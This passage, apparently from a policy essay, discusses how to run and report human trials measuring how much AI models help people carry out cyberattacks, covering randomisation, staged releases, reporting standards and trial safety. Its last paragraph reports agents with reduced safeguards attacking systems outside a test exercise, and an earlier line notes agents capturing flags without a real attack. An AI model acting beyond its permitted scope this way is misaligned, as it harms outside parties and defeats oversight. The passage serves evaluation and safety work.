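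Researchers could also approach the second question by training participants. They can measure people's experience with AI beforehand and randomise experienced and inexperienced users separately, so that each trial group gets a similar mix. They could then give some people a few hours of instruction and others several weeks. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, although images might have helped them troubleshoot their experiments. Researchers could at least tell everyone about such features in a short introduction.

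Some trials could use the staged releases that developers already run. OpenAI planned to take several weeks to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all approved customers of its programme for authorised security work. If a company chose the order at random, it could compare what early customers found with what later customers found while still waiting for access. This would measure uplift among working professionals, who are expensive to recruit for an ordinary trial, but not among criminals. The comparison would end once everyone had access.

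Interviewees also suggested having AI agents try the tasks before human participants do. An agent can quickly find a broken target or a way to get the flag without an attack. It cannot show whether a novice will understand the instructions, so a small pilot with people would still be needed.

### Should developers have to report uplift?

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require AI developers to report the potential uplift from their models. This would make some unpublished results public and make it harder for a company to publish only reassuring trials. But the word "potential" could let a developer comply without testing any people, if a benchmark score counts as evidence of uplift, as it did in the Shanghai report. To prevent that, the rule would have to define uplift as a comparison with a control group, or require developers to state when they have not measured it.

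A reporting standard would specify what else developers must disclose. Paskov and colleagues cite STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. For a hacking trial, readers would need to know at least who took part, how long they had, what the control group could use, and which model, scaffold and safeguards the AI-assisted group had. They would also need results, with margins of error, for everyone who started, including those who gave up.

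Small companies can reasonably object to the cost, because they might not be able to afford a trial for every product. The METR post suggests that AI companies could pool their contributions or that government institutes could run the trials. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions to test models before release. Independent trials would also be more credible, because a developer has an interest in finding little uplift.

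Trials need not delay every release if developers report on a regular schedule. Anthropic already commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, separately from individual releases. A twice-yearly trial would fit that schedule, though Anthropic would have to add cyberattacks to the risks these reports must cover.

A detailed report could show attackers which parts of an attack AI helps with most. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest publishing the methods and main results, giving sensitive details only to approved readers, and having advisory boards review what is safe to release. This protects the public but makes it harder for outside researchers to check the conclusions.

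Trials with agents can also cause harm while they run. A chatbot can only advise, but an agent with weak safeguards can attack systems outside the exercise, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test the full range of cyber risks. In a trial, dozens of inexperienced people might be running such agents at once. The researchers would have to isolate the practice network, monitor every session and be able to stop an agent immediately. Cutting off the internet would be safer but could make the measured uplift too low. One compromise is to provide saved copies of useful websites, so that participants and agents can look things up without reaching outside systems.
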